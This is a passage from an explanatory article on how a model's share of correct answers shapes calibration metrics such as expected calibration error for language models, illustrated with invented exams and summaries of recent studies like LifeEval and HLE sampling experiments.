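# How base rates of correct and confident answers affect calibration metrics for language models

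## Confidence, correctness and the share of right answers

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster claims to be and how often the forecaster is right. A meteorologist's 70% forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she makes them. A language model can likewise attach a confidence to each answer, meaning the probability it assigns to the answer being correct. Researchers mark the answers, compare the marks with the confidence, and usually summarize the comparison in one number, such as the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) or the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome).

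Calibration metrics depend on the share of questions a model answers correctly, as well as on how well its confidence separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. A model that assigns confidence in the same way on an easy exam and a hard one can therefore appear well calibrated on the first and badly calibrated on the second.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a whole collection of answers and is separate from accuracy. In their example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. A model that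 gets only 10% of its answers right can also be calibrated, if it reports 10% confidence in each.

The standard way to plot calibration is a reliability diagram. To draw one, an analyst sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each group against the group's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence (90% confidence, 70% correct), and points above it indicate underconfidence. The analyst chooses how to group the answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, used ten equal intervals plus a separate group for answers given with exactly 100% confidence, while other researchers prefer groups with equal numbers of answers.

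Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on six question sets. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points overall. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school entrance test, but underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading passages, where they did very well.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

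The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed each model the question again with its own full response and asked for a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model that can hold a conversation. The numbers tend to be round, as people's are. On one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

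Stated percentages also shift with the wording of the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers fixed and reworded the request without changing its meaning, and the percentages moved by four to eight points on average. Stated confidence also depends on whose answer the model appears to be judging. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) present the same answer as either the model's own or the user's. They cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer that appears to be their own.

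Confidence can also be measured from the model's internal probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had an Anthropic model answer a question, then showed it the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They used the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as its next output as the measure of confidence, and called it P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. It improved when the prompt contained examples, and for short answers it improved further when the model also saw several of its other attempts at the question. The method requires access to output probabilities, which not every provider offers. Michael and colleagues, for example, could not get them for OpenAI's o3.

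Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated samples doesn't require the model to assess itself. Yang and colleagues put each question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the generation, and took the share of runs whose answer matched that of the first run. If seven of the ten runs give "Thomas Jefferson" and the first run is among them, the confidence is 70%. Since the first run always matches itself, confidence can't fall below 10%, which matters on question sets where the model is right less than 10% of the time. Agreement also fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra samples for each of 100 trivia questions, and for one of their two models, all three samples supported the wrong answer in four of its nine errors.

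It is still unclear which of these signals is best. In that trivia study, stated percentages distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did, but the finding rests on fewer than ten errors per model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all the methods on 50 graduate-level science questions put to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Agreement had the strongest rank correlation with correctness, but stated confidence did better on another measure, and every difference was within wide error margins. None of the signals predicted correctness well on 50 competition mathematics problems. A model can be well calibrated on one signal and badly on another, so calibration results need to be labelled with the signal used.

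### The base rate and the four kinds of answer

However confidence is measured, each answer has two labels, its confidence and its correctness. A model's base rate of correct answers, written *a*, is the share of questions in a set that it answers correctly, which is its accuracy on that set. This rate depends on both the model and the questions, so the same model can have a different *a* on each set.

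If confidence is either high or low, there are four kinds of answer: confident right, confident wrong, doubtful right and doubtful wrong. This two-by-two table comes from psychology research on how well people judge their own performance. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, treat it as the starting point for every measure in that field. They call confident right answers "type 2 hits" and confident wrong ones "type 2 false alarms". "Type 2" means the judgment is about one's own answer rather than the outside world.

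Two rates describe how confidence behaves in such a table: the share of right answers that are confident and the share of wrong answers that are confident. Both have since been used in work on language models. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) computes them at every possible cut-off between high and low confidence, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them for models that give a plain yes or no about whether they know the answer. The second paper also warns against the shortcut of counting how often confidence and correctness agree. A model with 90% accuracy that is confident about everything scores 90% on that count, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

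Together, the two rates are the simplest description of how a model's confidence is distributed among its right answers and, separately, among its wrong ones. These two distributions can be called the model's confidence behaviour.

### One model, three exams

Suppose a model always reports its confidence as either 90% or 30%. It reports 90% on 80% of its right answers and on 40% of its wrong ones, and 30% on the rest. These figures are invented, but a high rate of confident errors is plausible. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) plotted stated confidence separately for right and wrong answers in six pairings of model and question set, and found that the wrong answers received high scores, which did little to distinguish them from the right ones.

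Suppose this model is tested on three exams of 1,000 questions each, and its accuracy is 90% on the first, 50% on the second and 10% on the third. Its confidence behaviour is the same on all three.

| | Accuracy 90% | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident right (90%, correct) | 720 | 400 | 80 |
| Confident wrong (90%, incorrect) | 40 | 200 | 360 |
| Doubtful right (30%, correct) | 180 | 100 | 20 |
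| Doubtful wrong (30%, incorrect) | 60 | 300 | 540 |
| Share correct among the "90%" answers | 94.7% | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| Share correct among the "30%" answers | 75.0% | 25.0% | 3.6% |

On the easiest exam, the model assigns 90% confidence to 760 answers, of which 720 (95%) are correct. On the hardest, it assigns 90% confidence to 440 answers, of which only 80 (18%) are correct. The stated confidence is therefore slightly too low on the easiest exam and far too high on the hardest.

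Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result. For this model,

P(right | "90%") = 0.8*a* / (0.8*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*)).

The numerator is the share of all questions that get confident right answers, and the denominator is the share that get confident answers, right or wrong. The rule is easier to use with odds. The model reports 90% twice as often on right answers as on wrong ones (0.8 against 0.4), so on every exam a report of 90% doubles the odds that an answer is right. At 50% accuracy, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of 66.7%. At 10% accuracy, they rise from 1:9 to 2:9, or 18.2%.

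Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests. Accuracy corresponds to prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease, and a report of 90% corresponds to a positive result. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the same formula for a test's positive predictive value, the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. The common mistake is to confuse this with the chance that someone who is ill gets a positive result. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of the PSA blood test, which is positive for about 86% of men with prostate cancer. That does not mean a man with a positive result almost certainly has cancer. Similarly, knowing that the model is confident on 80% of its right answers is not enough to work out how many of its confident answers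 are right.

The model has two points on a reliability diagram, one at 30% and one at 90%. On the easiest exam, both lie above the diagonal, so the model appears underconfident. On the hardest exam, both lie far below it, so the model appears overconfident. No single accuracy puts both points on the diagonal, because the "90%" answers are right 90% of the time when accuracy is about 82%, and the "30%" answers are right 30% of the time when accuracy is about 56%.

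The model assigns confidence in the same way on both exams, but the share of its "90%" answers that are right differs between them. Calibration concerns this share, which depends on both how the model assigns confidence and the base rate of correct answers.

### When confidence behaviour changes with difficulty

Holding confidence behaviour fixed isolates the effect of accuracy, but it is a simplification. Yang and colleagues make the same assumption in their mathematical analysis, where two models share the same distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong ones and differ only in accuracy. They present this as an illustration and do not claim that real models behave this way. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* similarly treats a test's error rates as stable for practical purposes, but grants that they can vary somewhat with prevalence. Fleming and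 Lau assume that difficulty stays roughly constant, and note that the same person seems better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on an easy task than on a hard one.

Language models report higher confidence on easier questions. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, in which a model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess falls within a set margin. Official US life tables supply the true probability. With a margin of one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. The wider margin therefore raised confidence by only 46 points, while accuracy rose by 82.

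A fall in average confidence does not by itself prove that the confidence behaviour has changed. In the invented example, average confidence drops from 75.6% on the easiest exam to 56.4% on the hardest because more answers are wrong, and wrong answers are given 30% confidence more often than right ones. LifeEval is stronger evidence because chance determines whether a particular guess comes true. For the same person and margin, a model has no basis for being more confident in the guesses that succeed than in those that fail, so if its confidence rises with the margin, it must rise for both.

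Models differ greatly in how much they adjust their confidence to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew as LifeEval questions became harder, on a scale where a value near 1 means that confidence barely changes and a value near 0 means that it falls as much as accuracy does. Claude Haiku 3, a 2024 chat model from Anthropic, scored 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 Chinese reasoning model, scored 0.053. A fixed confidence behaviour therefore describes Claude Haiku 3 fairly well on this test but describes DeepSeek-R1 poorly. However, difficulty is unusually easy to see in LifeEval because the question states the margin.

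A model's confidence can vary with problem difficulty even among the answers it gets right. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) rated each of 1,000 mathematics problems by the share of other models that failed it, then looked only at problems the model under study had solved. Its answers varied more across rewordings when more of the other models had failed the problem, with rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.55 on the two problem sets. In one case a model solved a hard problem, then gave the same answer to only two of seven rewordings. If agreement across rewordings is used as the confidence measure, a harder exam will therefore tend to lower the share of right answers that count as confident. The model's uncertainty over each successive word correlated much more weakly with difficulty (0.15 and 0.13), so the fixed-behaviour assumption may be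 more accurate for some signals than for others.

At 50% accuracy, answers given "90%" confidence are right nine times in ten only if the model is nine times as likely to report "90%" for a right answer as for a wrong one. At 10% accuracy, it must be 81 times as likely, and the model in the example is only twice as likely.

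## How accuracy enters the calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, turns a reliability diagram into one number. An analyst measures how far each group of answers lies from the diagonal, weights that distance by the group's share of all answers, and adds up the results:

ECE = Σ *w* × |conf − acc|

The sum runs over the groups. For each group, *w* is its share of all answers, conf is its average confidence, and acc is the share of its answers that are correct. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

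The RMS (root mean square) calibration error uses the same groups, but squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √(Σ *w* × (conf − acc)²)

The RMS calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, which gives large gaps more weight. For the same groups, ECE is never larger than the RMS error, as *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) notes, and the two are equal only when every group has a gap of the same size. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues thought the RMS version was better motivated in theory but less widely used. Recent benchmarks do use it, including *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 challenges in theoretical computer science, which takes its formula from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test.

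Both errors also depend on how the analyst groups the answers, so the same answers can produce somewhat different figures in different papers.

### The error on three exams

The invented model from the three exams reports only two confidence levels, 90% and 30%, so its answers fall into two groups. In this table, a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence.

| | Accuracy 90% | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 10% |
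|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers given "90%" | 76% | 60% | 44% |
| Gap among the "90%" answers | −0.047 | +0.233 | +0.718 |
| Share of answers given "30%" | 24% | 40% | 56% |
| Gap among the "30%" answers | −0.450 | +0.050 | +0.264 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | −0.144 | +0.160 | +0.464 |
| ECE | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.464 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.224 | 0.183 | 0.516 |

On the easiest exam, ECE is 0.76 × 0.047 + 0.24 × 0.450 = 0.144. Three quarters of that comes from the doubtful answers, whereas on the hardest exam most of the error comes from the confident answers.

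The errors at 90% and 50% accuracy look alike, but the model is underconfident on the easiest exam and overconfident on the other two. ECE doesn't show this difference because its formula takes absolute values. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that a nonzero ECE can even mix overconfidence in some groups with underconfidence in others. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy alongside ECE shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does this in an audit that includes MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam on which its main models got only 16% to 29% right and were all overconfident.

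ECE and RMS error can also rank the model's calibration on two exams differently. ECE is slightly lower at 90% accuracy than at 50%, but RMS error is higher because a small group on the easiest exam has a very large gap, which squaring magnifies.

### Two exact formulas

Yang and colleagues work out how ECE depends on accuracy in two simple cases. In the simpler one, a model gives every answer the same confidence *q*. All its answers fall into one group, whose average confidence is *q* and whose accuracy is *a*, so

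ECE = |*a* − *q*|.

A model that always says 80% has no calibration error on an exam where it gets 80% right, and its error grows by one point for every point that accuracy moves away from 80%, in either direction. The RMS calibration error is the same, since there is only one gap between confidence and accuracy to square.

The other case allows confidence to vary but requires every group to be overconfident. Each gap is then positive, so the absolute-value signs can go, and the weighted sum becomes average confidence minus accuracy. Let μ₁ be the model's average confidence on its right answers and μ₀ its average confidence on its wrong ones. Since a share *a* of all answers is right, average confidence is *a*μ₁ + (1 − *a*)μ₀. Subtracting *a* gives

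ECE = *a*μ₁ + (1 − *a*)μ₀ − *a* = μ₀ − *a*(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

For the model on the three exams, μ₁ is 0.78 and μ₀ is 0.54, so the formula becomes 0.54 − 0.76*a*. It gives 0.160 at 50% accuracy and 0.464 at 10%, which are the values in the table.

The number multiplying *a* can also be written as 1 − (μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ − μ₀ is the separation between average confidence on right and on wrong answers. This number is never negative, so if two overconfident models have the same confidence behaviour, the more accurate one can't have the higher ECE. Accuracy affects the error most when separation is small. With no separation, ten extra points of accuracy reduce the error by ten points, compared with 7.6 in the example.

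The formula stops holding as soon as one group becomes underconfident. For this model, that happens to the "30%" answers once accuracy passes 56%. At 70% accuracy, the formula gives 0.008, but the actual ECE is 0.096. The "90%" answers are still overconfident while the "30%" answers are underconfident, so their gaps cancel in the formula but add up in ECE.

Above 82% accuracy, both groups are underconfident, so ECE equals accuracy minus average confidence, or 0.76*a* − 0.54, and rises with accuracy instead of falling. ECE is lowest, at 0.082, when accuracy is 82%, and reaches 0.22 when the model answers every question correctly. This range matters in practice because the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested tended to be underconfident on the question sets that were easy for them.

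At any level of accuracy, a model's ECE is at least the absolute difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never raises the calibration error. After the replacement, every answer has the same confidence, so the error equals that difference. A model with an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 40% therefore has an ECE of at least 0.35, however its confidence is distributed across answers.

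### Always certain and always average

Suppose a model assigns 100% confidence to every answer. Setting *q* to 1 in the constant-confidence formula gives an ECE of 1 − *a*, which is the model's error rate. If a new version gets 80% of answers right instead of 60%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.20, even though it still assigns 100% confidence to every answer.

Some real models come close to this. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-tuned models, with three to nine billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three open reasoning models. When the models were sampled ten times on each question in a mathematics training set,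 fewer than 5% of the responses had confidence below 50%. Confidence was concentrated at a few high values, even for wrong answers.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured this effect on the calibration error. They asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model 1,500 short factual questions and had it estimate how likely its answers were to be correct. It reported near-certainty whether it was right or wrong, and its RMS calibration error was 0.778. A model that always claimed complete certainty would have the same error if it got about 22% of the questions right. When they instead measured confidence by agreement among 16 sampled answers, the error fell to 0.251. Because the answers came from the same model, the improvement reflects a better confidence signal rather than higher accuracy.

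*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. On the exam with 90% accuracy, an always-certain model has an ECE of 0.10, while the model that reports 90% or 30% has an ECE of 0.144, even though its confidence carries some information about which answers are wrong. Both models have the same accuracy, so accuracy can't explain the difference in ECE.

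If a constant confidence *q* equals the model's accuracy *a*, both ECE and RMS error are zero. But, as with the model that always gives 70%, the confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, give this as a reason not to rely on ECE alone when training reasoning models.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, estimated a widely used image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images, then used that one figure as the confidence for every prediction on another 40,000. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, whereas temperature scaling, a standard method that rescales a model's confidence, reduced it only to 0.026. Accuracy stayed at 85.14% because the predictions hadn't changed, but the Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275. The constant would look like the best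 method in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE, and Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little else.

Training can also lower a language model's ECE without improving its AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. This happened when Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for the squared difference between confidence and outcome. They explain that the model moved its confidence among a few values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy, without learning to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

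Confidence that matches accuracy on one set of questions may not match it on another. Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on two mathematics sets of different difficulty. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt was 39.1% lower on the harder set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This is why Matta and colleagues describe calibration as a property of confidence paired with a particular set of questions. Confidence can be perfectly calibrated on a whole set and badly calibrated on part of it. On the wrong answers alone, for instance, accuracy is zero, so any confidence above zero counts as error.

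The ECE of four ways of assigning confidence, on the three exams from before, shows how much depends on the set:

| | Accuracy 90% | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 90% or 30%, as in the example | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.464 |
| Always says 100% | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Always says 90% | 0 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Always states its accuracy on that exam | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last model needs only an accurate estimate of its overall score on each exam. Such an estimate is useful, and many models lack one.

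Hartline and colleagues show that a constant forecast can have a lower ECE than a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. On a large sample, always saying 50% gives an ECE close to zero, while stating each true probability gives an ECE of at least one third. This is because nearly every truthful forecast is different and forms its own group, in which the outcome is either 0 or 1. Wider groups reduce this penalty, which comes from estimating accuracy on finite samples, but the truthful forecaster still never gets a lower ECE than the constant equal to her average forecast.

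### Whether accuracy is a confounder

Yang and colleagues argue that accuracy "confounds" comparisons of ECE between models. A confounder in the usual sense affects both the thing under comparison and the outcome. If doctors give a new drug mainly to older patients, who die more often anyway, age confounds a comparison of death rates between the new and old drugs. In their argument, the choice of model corresponds to the drug, the correctness of each answer to the patient's age, and the calibration loss to the patient's death.

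The parallel is imperfect because a patient's age is fixed before she takes the drug, while whether an answer is correct depends on which model gave it. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) proposes a definition that covers only factors fixed before the exposure, which would exclude accuracy. "Mediator", meaning a step on the path from cause to effect, seems a better word. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest that better accuracy "mediated" some of the apparent calibration gains of reasoning models. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) observes that different literatures use "confounder" in diverse and vague ways, so the dispute is partly about vocabulary. But calling accuracy a confounder suggests that it distorts the calibration error, and that the true error is whatever remains after removing its influence.

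Calibration error is meant to compare confidence with accuracy. If accuracy falls while confidence stays the same, the confidence is less trustworthy, so the error should rise. The ECE of 0.464 on the hardest exam reflects a real problem for a user who takes the model's "90%" literally.

Medical researchers treat the equivalent problem as a real error. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* applied a risk model built on patients in Heidelberg, 46% of whom had significant cancer, at a British hospital where 29% did. The model overestimated risk there, and the researchers attributed this mainly to the difference in prevalence. They published a version adjusted for prevalence alongside the original. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* describes a simple adjustment of this kind, which re-estimates the model's baseline on the new patients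 so that the average predicted risk matches the observed rate. Although the error came from a change in the base rate, doctors using the unadjusted model would still have given patients risk estimates that were too high.

The evidence from language models doesn't settle how much of any ECE difference is due to accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of stronger and weaker models on five question sets, and found that the larger the stronger model's lead in accuracy, the larger its advantage in ECE tended to be (a correlation of −0.67 between the two differences, over 40 comparisons). This fits their argument, but it would also appear if stronger models were better at judging their own answers. Some correlation is expected anyway, because accuracy is subtracted in calculating an overconfident model's ECE.

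Other results show that the link can be weak. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between ECE and accuracy across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. They took confidence from the probabilities that a model assigned to lettered answer options, and those probabilities were well calibrated over the whole collection. If confidence falls along with accuracy, ECE need not rise on harder tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that accuracy and calibration tend to improve together across models, but with a correlation "far from perfect". In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, though they used the Brier score rather than ECE.

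Yang and colleagues are right to reject the common reading that a lower ECE means better self-knowledge. Suppose two models take the same exam, both with the confidence behaviour of the invented model, and one gets 50% right while the other gets 10%. Their ECEs are 0.160 and 0.464. The whole difference of 0.304 comes from accuracy (0.4 × 0.76), and their confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones equally well.

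The weaker model does assess its own answers less accurately in one sense, because its confidence is much too high for this exam. Fleming and Lau distinguish bias, a general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough, from sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. The weaker model has a much larger bias, but its ECE is not evidence that it has less sensitivity.

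The difference in ECE would disappear if each model's two confidence levels were replaced with its accuracy at those levels. For the stronger model, 90% would become 67% and 30% would become 25%. For the weaker model, the two levels would become 18% and 4%. Both models would then have an ECE of zero, and each would still be more confident in the same answers as before.

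## Why calibration error runs high on hard question sets

On the three invented exams, the same confidence behaviour produced underconfidence when accuracy was high and overconfidence when it was low. People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. They tend to be more overconfident as questions get harder, and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues, who looked for this effect in language models, cite an early human study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977), *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?*

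### Regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues regard regression to the mean as the simplest explanation. When two quantities are only loosely related, an extreme value of one tends to go with a less extreme value of the other. A hard exam lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only as far as the test-taker notices the difficulty. Michael and colleagues credit this premise to Erev, Wallsten and Budescu's *Simultaneous over- and underconfidence* (1994). If confidence follows accuracy imperfectly, it falls too little on hard exams and rises too little on easy ones, even in someone who isn't generally overconfident.

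Calibration error can be high on hard questions even when a model is perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose an exam has 500 easy questions, of which a model gets 80% right, and 500 hard ones, of which it gets 20% right. The model correctly classifies 75% of each kind as easy or hard. Of the 500 questions it labels easy, 375 are easy and 125 are hard, so it gets 300 + 25 = 325 right, or 65%. It gets 35% of the 500 it labels hard right. It therefore reports 65% confidence on questions it labels easy and 35% on those it labels hard.

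| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model takes to be easy | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Questions the model takes to be hard | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Questions that are easy | 80% | 57.5% | −22.5 points |
| Questions that are hard | 20% | 42.5% | +22.5 points |

This model's confidence is exactly right given the information available to it. But an analyst who publishes the 500 hard questions as a separate benchmark will measure an ECE of 0.225, all from overconfidence. The 500 easy questions alone would give the same ECE, all from underconfidence.

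The hard–easy effect is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment if the questions' difficulty is hidden from the model, and much stronger evidence if it is visible.

### Eleven models on six question sets

The overall averages of 88% confidence and 79% accuracy in Michael and colleagues' study, whose analysis plan they registered in advance, conceal large differences between the six question sets. The results on two of them, logic puzzles from the law-school entrance test (LSAT) and SAT reading passages, illustrate the effect:

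| Model | LSAT accuracy | LSAT confidence | SAT accuracy | SAT confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 29.1% | 67.4% | 88.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.4% | 71.4% | 98.8% | 82.6% |
| o3 | 96.5% | 81.5% | 97.7% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 92.7% |

Claude Haiku 3 had almost the same average confidence on both sets, although its accuracy differed by 59 points. It was overconfident by 38 points on the puzzles and underconfident by 21 on the reading passages. GPT-4o was more confident on the set where it did far worse.

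Four of the eleven models solved at least 95% of the puzzles and had ECEs between 0.01 and 0.15, while the other seven solved between 29% and 45% and had ECEs between 0.32 and 0.57. A benchmark's difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as on the questions, and a set that makes one generation of models look badly overconfident can make the next look well calibrated or even underconfident. These figures come from only 86 puzzles because Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form.

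On another set, HaluEval, the researchers fixed the accuracy themselves. They gave each model ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, presented these as the model's own, and asked only for its confidence. Average confidence ranged from 54% for o3, which had an ECE of 0.02, to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4, which had an ECE of 0.45. The base rate can't explain this difference, because accuracy was 52% for every model.

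### Changing only the difficulty

LSAT puzzles and SAT passages differ in more than difficulty, so a model might be overconfident on logic puzzles because of something peculiar to them. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, the test in which models guess a person's age at death, to vary difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same.

The margin is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For each combination of sex, age and margin, Michael and colleagues used the life tables to calculate the chance that the best possible guess would succeed, which is the highest expected score on the question. They defined difficulty as one minus that chance. Over the whole test, the best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time. They scored each guess by its true probability of success instead of checking it against one person's death, so luck doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

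On average, the models were overconfident by almost 25 points with the one-year margin and underconfident by more than 11 with the twenty-year margin.

The slope of overconfidence against difficulty averaged 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models. At a slope of 0.732, a model's confidence falls by only about 2.7 points when the best achievable accuracy falls by ten.

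| | Average accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 |

Accuracy is nearly the same in every row because the life tables limit how well any model can do, and a sensible guess comes close to that limit. The differences in ECE must come from the models' confidence. GPT-4o's confidence exceeds its accuracy by a misleadingly small five points overall, partly because its underconfidence on easy questions offsets its overconfidence on hard ones.

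Hidden difficulty can't explain the chat models' calibration error here, since the margin is given in the question. A model that gives similar confidence for a one-year and a twenty-year margin isn't using that information.

The reasoning models' low slopes could instead arise because some models may have memorized the life tables, which are public, during training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning behind each response for signs of memorization. It found strong evidence in 22% of all responses, including more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in none from Claude Haiku 3.

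On the responses with no sign of memorization, the average slopes barely changed (0.197 and 0.728). This check is weak for some models, though. Only 36 of o3's 751 responses showed no sign of memorization, and on those its slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test because it had 692 such responses. Its slope on them was 0.177, so a model can adjust its confidence well on this task without reciting the tables.

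### Confidence from repeated samples

Stated confidence might exaggerate the problem, since models tend to give high numbers when asked how confident they are. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with confidence measured by repeated sampling. They asked five commercial models each question 50 times, had GPT-5.4 group the answers by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They call the resulting calibration error Sem-ECE. One of their three question sets was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an expert-level test covering dozens of subjects.

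| Model, on HLE | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, sampled confidence | ECE, sampled with held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.1% | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15.1% | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.523 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6.9% | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Large | 5.3% | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.675 |

Sampling lowered the calibration error for four of the five models, but the error remained very high. Part of the reduction may come from the researchers counting stated confidence as 100% when they couldn't read a number from a response.

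Sampled confidence is also biased upward, most strongly on questions where a model's answers vary from sample to sample. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one will usually appear more often in ten samples by chance. The more common answer's share averages 62%, even though its true share is 50%. With 50 samples, the average is still about 56%. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which economists call the winner's curse.

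Wang, Xiao and colleagues removed the winner's curse bias by using half of the samples to choose the answer and the other half to measure how common it was. They proved that on questions where the top answers are almost equally common, this lowers the calibration error whenever the model is overconfident. On HLE, the correction lowered ECE by less than two points for every model (last column of the table), so the bias explains very little of the error.

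Most of the calibration error on hard question sets comes from models repeating the same wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 often did this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where its sampled confidence averaged 83.5% but it got 48.2% right. Its stated confidence was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.203, compared with 0.353 for its sampled confidence.

For all five models, both stated and sampled confidence had their highest expected calibration error (ECE) on HLE, so the high error there doesn't depend on asking models for a number. Calibration error was lower on SimpleQA and on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things. The models got between 23% and 61% right on those two sets.

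### Questions chosen because models failed them

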